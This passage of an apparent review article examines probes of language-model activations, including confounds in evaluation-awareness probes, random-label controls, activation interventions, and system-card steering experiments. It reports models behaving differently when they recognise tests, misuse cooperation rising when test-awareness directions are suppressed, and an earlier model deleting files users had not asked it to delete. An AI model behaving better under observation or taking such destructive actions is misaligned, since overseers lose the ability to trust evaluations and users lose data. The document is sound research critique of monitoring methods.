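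*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used a stronger baseline that combined several kinds of output information. Adding activations raised the AUROC for detecting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, in which correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. On their own, the probes scored higher on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, but the output baseline was already close to perfect there, so activations could add little. For Qwen, knowing which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.98. A probe's high score is therefore weak evidence that activations add information beyond the output.

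### Removing output confidence

Another approach is to remove the influence of output confidence statistically and measure what is left. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, did this while models predicted ordinary text from Wikipedia. The outcome was the loss at each token:

ℓ = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A high loss means that the model predicted the token badly. Output confidence partly predicts the loss, because a model that spreads its probability over many tokens usually gives little to the right one. A probe could therefore predict the loss well just by detecting low confidence.

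Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities go together once the influence of a third has been removed. Carmichael first ranked the tokens on each quantity. He then predicted the probe's ranks from the ranks for confidence and for the overall size of the activation, and predicted the ranks for loss in the same way. The partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of these two predictions. With confidence c as the only control, it can be calculated directly:

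r(s, ℓ | c) = (r_sℓ − r_sc · r_ℓc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_ℓc²))

Here, s is the probe's score, and each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the quantities. Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and both have a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, controlling for confidence and the size of the activation reduced the correlation between a probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Confidence accounted for the entire drop. When Carmichael also controlled for how widely the model spread its probability over all tokens, the correlation fell to 0.211. In a separate test, he trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer's activations, from which the model computes its output directly. Controlling for that network's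 predictions as well as confidence left a correlation of 0.140. The probe therefore detected some information in the middle layers that this network did not extract from the final layer.

Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence and activation size reduced the correlation by an average of 60.3%. The reduction ranged from 43.8% in GPT-2 to 75.8%. These percentages measure the fall in a correlation coefficient, not the share of the probe's information that was about confidence.

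In several models, almost nothing remained:

| Model | After controlling for confidence and activation size | After also controlling for the final-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |

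Carmichael treats values below 0.15 as too weak to count as a readable signal, though they may not be zero. For Pythia 1.4B, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged −0.002 and never reached the real probe's score. But Carmichael searched every layer of the four weak models and found no usable signal, and trying nonlinear probes on three of them did not change that.

The paper's title attributes these differences to architecture. The best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text with nearly the same procedure. The signal was weak in the two sizes with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and in a second version of one of them. No other size in the family had either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison cannot show which matters. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had very different results despite having the same width and the same numbers of layers and heads, so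 architecture is not the whole explanation. Pythia 1.4B, one of the two sizes with a weak signal, did form the signal early in training, when its partial correlation was 0.314, but the signal later faded even as the model became better at predicting text.

### Errors that confidence misses

Carmichael argues that the remaining signal is useful because it identifies errors that output confidence misses. He compared two monitors, one based on confidence and one on a probe, by flagging the 20% of cases ranked most suspicious by each and counting the errors that only the probe flagged. He tested three models on three sets of questions. In seven of the nine combinations, the errors flagged only by the probe made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. The probes had been trained only on Wikipedia text, without any examples from these tasks.

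However, a second monitor will catch some additional errors even if it flags cases at random. Carmichael calculated this baseline for GPT-2 on ordinary text, counting every token with above-median loss as an error. A random monitor would catch an additional 13.0% of the errors, and the probe caught an additional 14.9%, so the activations contributed 1.9 percentage points. They contributed 2.7 points when each monitor flagged only 10% of cases. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost no remaining signal, the probe caught an additional 12.0% of errors on ordinary text when each monitor flagged 20% of cases.

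Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for the question sets, so we can't tell from the figure of one in eight how much the activations helped there. Two monitors also raise more alarms than one, so a fairer comparison would let the confidence monitor flag as many cases as both monitors do together, and see which approach catches more errors. The probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57 on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, so they were of little or no use for detecting errors that read naturally.

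### Hard questions and bad attempts

A probe should have to outperform predictions based on the question alone, as well as those based on the model's output confidence. In the study by Kazei described in the first section, the activations of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the question alone. On obscure questions, they made the predictions 2.5 points worse.

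Activations helped more in predicting whether a model that was not going to answer correctly would refuse or give a wrong answer. The gain was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei suggests the difference arises because the model itself produces a refusal, so its activations must carry whatever leads to it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent at all.

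Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On two collections of trivia questions, its activations predicted whether its answers were correct 21 to 25 points better than the question alone did. The gain was only about 6 points for the slightly larger Qwen3-4B on one of those collections, so size does not explain the result. Yet Carmichael found almost nothing beyond output confidence in some models, including Llama 3.2 3B.

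Both findings can be true. Kazei controlled for the question but not for the model's confidence in its answer, so Llama's output probabilities might contain much of the same information as its activations. The two researchers also predicted different things: one predicted whole answers and the other single tokens. Measuring Kazei's outcome with Carmichael's controls would help to settle whether the activations reveal more than the output does.

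Once a model has written something, the visible text can also predict whether it is correct, sometimes better than the activations do. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions instead of judging ones supplied to them. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the text, including its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95 under strict grading, compared with 0.82 for probes of the activations. These models usually failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without access to the activations.

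A probe may recognize hard questions without detecting anything about a particular attempt. Kirin tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* by comparing responses to different questions, and then responses to the same question, using 1,164 logic puzzles. The probe used activations from the puzzle and the first 48 tokens of the looped model's reasoning, and Kirin kept only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

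When Kirin compared responses to different questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline using token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as the number of steps in its proof, reached 0.681. Combining the baseline with the activations gave 0.734, but the interval for this gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain may be zero. When he compared responses to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, since both responses in a pair answer the same question.

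However, a classifier that used only the text of the prompt and those 48 tokens chose the correct response in 75% of the same pairs. This fits the small advantage over text that the previous section described. Kirin also found that the incorrect response usually reached its final answer sooner. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect response did so and 52% of the time when it did not. The probe may therefore have detected that a response was about to finish early, which on these puzzles often meant a wrong answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, where timing hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, with an interval that included chance.

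## How can a probe measure something other than what its label says?

A probe can predict its label accurately by detecting any property that differs between the two groups of training examples. For instance, Kirin's probe for correct reasoning may have detected only which responses were about to finish early. If so, timing was a confound, a property that varies with the label.

A small example shows why accuracy can't expose a confound. Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a prompt comes from a test, and only two numbers in the activation matter. The first is 3 if the prompt is laid out like an exam question and −3 if not. The second is 1 if the prompt really comes from a test and −1 if not. With weights a and b, the probe's score is

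s = 3a·f + b·c

where f (for format) and c (for context) are each 1 or −1. If every test prompt in the data looks like an exam question and no other prompt does, f always equals c, and the score is simply (3a + b)·c. A probe that uses only format (a = 1/3, b = 0) then gives every prompt the same score as one that uses only context (a = 0, b = 1). More test data from the same sources would never separate them.

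The usual penalty on large weights worsens the problem by favoring whichever property has the larger numbers. The smallest weights that satisfy 3a + b = 1 are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so format contributes 0.9 of the score and context 0.1. An ordinary request laid out like an exam question (f = 1, c = −1) scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the probe classifies it as a test. A difference-of-means probe divides the score in the same proportions.

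### Probes for evaluation awareness

Developers judge a model's safety partly by its behaviour in tests, but the results are misleading if the model recognizes the tests and behaves differently in them. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and several groups have built probes to detect it. They commonly compare the model's activations on benchmark questions with its activations on ordinary chat messages, but the two kinds of text differ in format as well as purpose.

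In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used four sets of prompts to separate a prompt's format from whether it came from a test. The structured test prompts were exam questions and school mathematics problems from standard benchmarks. The free-form test prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. The free-form ordinary prompts were the opening messages of real chatbot conversations. For the structured ordinary prompts, Devbunova had another language model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

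Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way, on structured tests and free-form requests only. The two sets had 1,076 prompts each and matching lengths, so length could not give the answer away. A second probe trained on all four sets, which broke the link between format and context. Both used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe flagged as tests:

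| Prompts | Trained on the usual two sets | Trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detected format, flagging nearly all the ordinary requests that looked like benchmark questions and none of the test prompts that didn't. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic style without changing their structure left almost none of them flagged, so tone was not the cause. Answers that the rewriting model had filled in by mistake were not the cause either, since removing them raised the share of flagged multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70% to 94–95%.

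The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the context, but tested it only on held-out prompts from the same four sets. It could instead have learned to recognize the sources, for example by telling machine-written questions from human-written ones, and lines of dialogue from chatbot requests. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue has little to suggest a test, so it is unclear what test awareness a probe could have found there. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety-testing collections, although the model may not have recognized them as tests.

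Devbunova studied one model, used only linear probes, and acknowledges that some of the prompt sets are proxies. The usual probe still clearly failed, and it failed equally badly at every layer reported.

### Checking a probe against a model that marks tests

Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from how the model interpreted it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to signal openly when it recognizes a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep adding the sign but to stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

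How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the researchers told the model. When an instruction identified the model as one of the company's, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench prompts. The figure rose to 94.3% when the instruction added that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when it added that this was not an evaluation.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten linear probes. They built all ten on the original model, so that no probe could learn to predict the sign itself, and applied them to the retrained model just before it began to reason. Six came from reasoning in which the original model had or had not mentioned tests. The other four were directions from contrasting prompts, such as one that presents the other party as a real user and one that presents it as an AI evaluator. These are the AUROCs for the best probe and for one of the four directions:

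| Prompts | Best probe | Direction from contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The medians for the four directions ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and all four did worse than guessing on WildChat. The high scores on BBH mean little because prompts there begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe clearly beat guessing only on WildChat. Two other ways of reading activations did not do much better. One estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to produce, and the best of its 22 versions had a median of 0.717. The other is a second model trained to answer questions about activations, and its best median was 0.632.

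These results come from a single retrained model, and the retraining may have moved the signal away from where the probes looked for it. The sign may also have a narrower meaning than its label suggests. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark but rarely in answers to safety tests. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those it had flagged as possible tests of its behaviour (−0.09). Donnelly and colleagues may therefore have measured how well probes detect prompts that resemble exam questions. If so, the probes failed at a fairly easy version of the task.

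### Several abilities under one name

Part of the difficulty may be that "evaluation awareness" refers to more than one thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of it across 37 open models. For one measure, models had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. For another, they had to do this on Devbunova's four sets of prompts. A third was the AUROC of the best probe.

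Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was statistically significant (−0.79). Models that were better at spotting test transcripts changed their behaviour less when the researchers reframed harmful requests. Success on the transcripts did not correlate significantly with success on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) or with the probe's score (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues conclude that the name covers at least three weakly linked properties: a signal in the activations, a model's ability to identify tests, as shown by its answers, and how easily rewording disrupts that ability.

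With 32 to 36 models in each comparison, correlations weaker than about 0.33 would not be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out modest links. Noisy measures would also weaken any real link. But if all six measured a single ability well, most of the 15 correlations between them should have been strong.

Models' own answers depended on format in the same way as Devbunova's first probe. Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.676 on the transcripts but 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts. The best model on those prompts reached only 0.622.

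Nayan and colleagues also report contrary evidence. When they reworded prompts from a set of 400 labelled as testing or deployment, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's own answers about them fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded prompts, which they take as evidence of an internal signal that does not depend on format.

However, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that word counts alone separate the original 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the others are real user requests. Rewording the prompts can preserve that difference in subject matter, so a probe that detects subject matter could pass the same test.

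### Matched pairs

Researchers can remove such differences by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and put them in front of the same task texts. Each of the 36 pairings of a test introduction with an ordinary-use introduction gave a difference-of-means direction.

The wording of the introductions could still act as a confound, although the task texts no longer could. Two directions from the same introductions and different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Two directions from different introductions had an average cosine of 0.37, although all the directions were supposed to represent the same concept.

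The choice of introductions also determined whether a standard measure of evaluation awareness rose or fell with model size, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found correlations between the measure and size ranging from −0.99 to 0.94, with 21 combinations of introductions giving a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are too few for a reliable correlation, but each combination gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test prompts, and both signs appeared again in two other model families. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the measure.

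Matching the prompts used to build a probe does not help if the prompts used to test it are unmatched. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 matched pairs, then tested them on real conversations and on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, and random directions did not separate the prompts this way. This control shows that the direction detects a real difference between the two sources, but that difference could still be their format.

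Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe scores with what the models wrote. Another model judged whether the responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts showed awareness of a test. Across all layers and models, the strongest rank correlation between the scores and these judgements was below 0.19. For four of the six models, the strongest correlation was lower than the one for random directions. No model showed signs of awareness in more than 6.1% of its responses, so there was little variation to predict, but these results still don't support the label.

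### Random labels and selectivity

Even without a confound, a flexible probe can learn a task from its training data and owe little to how the network represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. They then defined

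selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small nonlinear network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing individual words.

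Later papers questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, because the task always gives a word the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

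Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on its real labels and on random ones, can't detect a confound. Devbunova's first probe would probably do badly on random labels and so have high selectivity, because format is present in the activations, but its label would still be wrong. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that activations genuinely encode the target property.

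Random labels are also useful for finding out what score a meaningless direction would get. Noël applied this to one of the earlier studies of model size, which had built its directions from n pairs of activations, a_i and b_i. He multiplied each difference by s_i, chosen at random to be 1 or −1:

d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

The random signs remove any consistent meaning but leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. In the study, a direction's score was the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero. Across eight comparisons, the average score of these meaningless directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score, and it was higher than the published score in two.

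A control can also target one suspected confound. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, controlled for position in the text. They copied single activations from a model's written reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. Probes predicted from the activation whether that answer would be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for a Llama model and 0.80 for a Qwen model. But activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe might only have been detecting position.

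To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position in the reasoning for different questions. Each position kept its success rate, but nothing else about an activation could predict its label. Probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the original scores. Shuffling also breaks the link between labels and questions, so this control does not rule out that the original probes scored higher by recognizing easy questions.

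### Structure in untrained networks

Another control is to probe a network with random weights instead of the trained one. Hewitt and Liang did this with a network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, although its selectivity was lower (20.6 against 31.4).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem extends well beyond probes. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. The paper collects similar results from AI research,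 in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on interventions produced plausible explanations of random networks.

Its own experiments compare a trained network with B copies that have random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. The researchers first trained probes on BERT, another early language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT at any layer. A random network can still give each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which patterns go with praise. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomized copies only at BERT's middle layers.

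In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors at the input of a small Pythia model already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomized layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the randomized ones, most clearly near the end of the network, so training had added some geographical structure beyond that in the word vectors.

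These comparisons show how much of a probe's success comes from the network's training and how much was available from the input. As the paper notes, they don't show that the information is missing from the trained network. Where the success comes from may not matter to someone who only wants a prediction, but it does matter to a claim that the network has learned a concept.

The paper proposes that researchers treat explanations of networks as statistical estimates. Researchers would state their exact question and how uncertain the answer is, then compare the result with suitable alternatives, such as randomized networks, shuffled labels or partly trained versions of the same network. This can take little computation, since 20 randomized copies are enough for a p-value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

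The paper also describes what is, in its view, a more fundamental problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well, and more precise estimates won't show which is right. In that case, it recommends reporting all of these explanations instead of choosing one. For a probe trained only on benchmark questions and chat messages, researchers would report both format and context as possible labels until someone tests the probe on prompts where the two differ.

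## Does the model itself use the signal?

A model doesn't necessarily use a signal that people can read from its activations. Training determines how later layers respond to an activation, and the probe's weights don't affect this, so a probe can predict accurately from a pattern that those layers don't use. Such a signal can still be useful for monitoring, which only requires prediction. But correcting a model by changing a signal works only if the model uses that signal.

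### Three ways to intervene

To find out whether a model acts on a signal, researchers change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

Erasure removes a direction from the activations at a chosen layer before the model continues. If the answers stay the same, the model may still have the information elsewhere. Suppose a property c is either 1 or −1, and an activation holds it twice, as h = (c, c). If a probe reads only the first number, erasing its direction leaves (0, c), and later layers can still recover c. Fitting a new probe after the erasure would reveal the second copy. Later layers can also recompute the property from other positions in the text, so a thorough test erases the direction at every layer.

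Another method copies activations from one run into another, which researchers call activation patching. They record a run in which the model answers correctly, start one in which it answers wrongly, replace the activation at one place with the recorded one, and let the model continue. If the right answer returns, the difference at that place was enough to restore it. Copying from the failed run into the successful one tests whether the original activation was needed. A whole activation holds much more than one signal, but the researcher can copy just the probe's score:

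h′ = h + ((w·h_source − w·h)/(w·w)) w

This gives h′ the same score as the source run and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α amplifies the direction and a negative one suppresses it. The researcher generates answers at several values of α and compares them with unsteered answers and with answers steered along random directions of the same length.

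| Intervention | If behaviour changes | If behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a direction | The behaviour depended on something along that direction | The model doesn't need it, or has the information elsewhere |
| Copying an activation or score | The difference between the runs at that place affects the behaviour | The difference doesn't matter there, or other parts outweigh it |
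| Steering | The network responds to the direction at that strength | The network ignores the direction, or the edit was too weak or in the wrong place |

Steering is the easiest of the three to overinterpret, because it can show that a direction is able to change behaviour without showing that the direction's normal variation does so.

### Right answers that don't reach the output

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make when the prompt contains the answer. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and asks for KEY1. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of 800 prompts correctly. In 64% of its errors, it gave a wrong word from a list of about 50 candidates. On those errors, a probe of the final layer picked the right word 73.9% of the time,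 compared with about 2% for guessing.

This was the best of four results, all from the same model. The probe's accuracy fell to 39.0% with 512 tokens of filler. On a task that gave one key several values and asked for the first, accuracy was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer.

Karim and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the answer but does not use it. However, the probe read the same activation that the model uses to compute its output. Apart from some rescaling, the model's score for each possible next word is also a weighted sum of that activation. The right word could have had a high score but not the highest, in which case the information affected the output, but not enough to make that word the model's answer. A probe halfway through the network was right only 8.3% of the time, so most of this information reached the last position in the second half of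 the network.

The researchers also copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. In three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late feed-forward networks counteracted this. Copying activations locates the failure better than the probe does because it changes what the model computes.

A simpler remedy was to repeat the correct value every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. But the repetition puts the value near the question again, so the result doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe found. The person writing the prompt must also know which value to repeat.

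Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a similar problem with questions that have no answer, such as requests to predict the future. A probe of its 15th layer separates answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, giving both kinds equal weight. Yet the model declined only 24.4% of about 1,030 unanswerable questions. It also declined 27.4% of the answerable ones, so whether it declined had little to do with whether the question had an answer. The unanswerable questions it answered scored as slightly more unanswerable on the difference-of-means direction than those it declined.

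These figures are correlations, and no intervention tested whether the direction affects refusals. The probe may also be partly detecting differences in subject or style, because the answerable questions came from existing question collections and the unanswerable ones were a separate set. If so, the 97.4% figure may overstate how clearly the model computed answerability.

### Trying to turn a signal into corrections

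In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use activations to correct a model's mistakes. They gave models 400 medical cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous, for example because of a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 65 of the hazardous cases (45.1%), while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

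The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But an AUROC and a detection rate are not on the same scale. The detection rate also depended on the keyword search used to decide whether each answer had flagged a hazard, and a better search raised it to 72.9% without any change to the model. The probe, meanwhile, could have separated many of the hazards from the harmless cases by detecting which cases were invented. A doctor had invented 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was invented would have an AUROC of 0.83. The actual probe scored 0.982, so it must have detected more than this, but that score probably overstates how clearly the activations represent danger.

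Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations in Qwen and in Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts. For Steerling, they counted results only on the invented cases.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
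| Qwen: set 20 hazard features to the levels seen in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling results show why random controls matter. Suppressing the hazard concepts corrected a fifth of the misses, although the concepts' names suggest that suppression should make detection worse. Suppressing random concepts had much the same effect, so the corrections don't show that the model uses the hazard concepts. The edits probably just disturbed the model enough to change some of its answers.

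The 20 features in Qwen came from a sparse autoencoder, and changing them altered no answers. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But changing random features also had no effect, so the edit may instead have been too weak.

Steering Qwen was the most successful method. At strength 5, it gained a net 10 correct detections, while steering in a random direction lost a net 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10, where steering worked best. They also computed the steering direction from the same hazards they tested it on, which favors the method. The counts cover only hazards, so they don't show how many harmless cases the steered model would wrongly flag.

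This experiment doesn't directly test whether Qwen uses the signal the probe detected. The steering direction ran from hazards the model missed to hazards it caught, and its cosine similarity with the direction separating hazards from harmless cases was only 0.50. Erasing or copying the probe's own score would have been a more direct test. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This would work whether or not the model uses the signal.

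### Large contributions with small effects

A part of the network can contribute heavily to a score even if altering another part would change the score more. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared each part's contribution with the effect of altering it in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model gives each response a quality score, and developers use these scores to train language models. Its last step is a weighted sum of the final activation, so the score can be split into one contribution from each part of the network, as a probe's score can.

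Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and feed-forward parts by the size of their contributions. He then ranked them again by how much the score changed when he replaced each part's activations during a preferred response with those from a rejected response to the same prompt.

The average correlation between the rankings by contribution and by effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. It would be strongly positive if large contributors also had large effects. For Skywork, on a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the last layer's feed-forward network was the biggest contributor, but replacing the first layer's changed the score most. Each average comes from only three pairs of responses, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, so the exact values mean little.

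Nadaf suggests that late parts have little effect because other routes through the network compensate for them. This can't be true of the last feed-forward network, since no layer comes after it to compensate. It may instead contribute about equally to both responses, so replacing one contribution with the other changes little. The large effects in the first layer may also be less informative than they look. Activations there mostly reflect the words in the text, so replacing them is similar to giving the model a different response to score. Copying can therefore identify a part that the score depends on without showing that this part judges quality.

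### Suppressing representations of being tested

Anthropic has used steering to investigate whether its models behave well in tests partly because they recognize that they are being tested. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes four directions built from contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the model as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as simply having a conversation. The researchers subtracted each direction at every layer while another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. As controls, they used directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

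Only the direction from the testing and conversation prompts had a clear effect. Suppressing it made the model mention less often that it was being tested and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in helping users with harmful requests and in following harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

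Steering barely changed other kinds of misconduct. When the model had opportunities to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, its misconduct stayed near zero under every form of steering, as did its scores for flattery and for helping to deceive users. Its accuracy on biology questions did not change significantly, so this test gave no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

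Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than its test results suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may help the model recognize attempted misuse, even by real users, in which case suppressing the direction would remove a useful defence. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that such directions represent only test awareness.

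The lack of change in blackmail is also hard to interpret, because the steering did not fully remove the signal. Steering nearly eliminated the model's statements about being tested, but a tool that puts activations into words still found signs of test awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes a similar experiment on an early version of that model. It used three directions, representing awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, though the rate stayed below those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without steering. Again, the largest increase was in cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. All three directions had an effect, compared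 with one of four in Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that the newer model relies more on test awareness, since the directions came from different prompts.

As of July 2026, it was still an open question whether models use these signals themselves. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the analysis of Claude Opus 5's internals used verbal descriptions of activations and reported no steering. Some descriptions referred to a grader when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned one. This is evidence that people can read such information from the activations, but not that it changed the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5, wrote in the same document that it is unclear whether models can act on test awareness they don't express, though there is some evidence that they can. It therefore could not be confident that the model's good behaviour in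 its tests would carry over to real use.

### Calm directions and destructive actions

Steering can also have effects that a direction's name does not suggest. Anthropic studied cases in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. The emotion directions came from activations on stories about characters who felt those emotions.

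Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them less common. This may be because steering changed how much the model reasoned before each action. It wrote less reasoning under the calm directions and more under the others, and more reasoning generally went with fewer destructive actions. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion directions push the model to act immediately and negative ones to stop and think.

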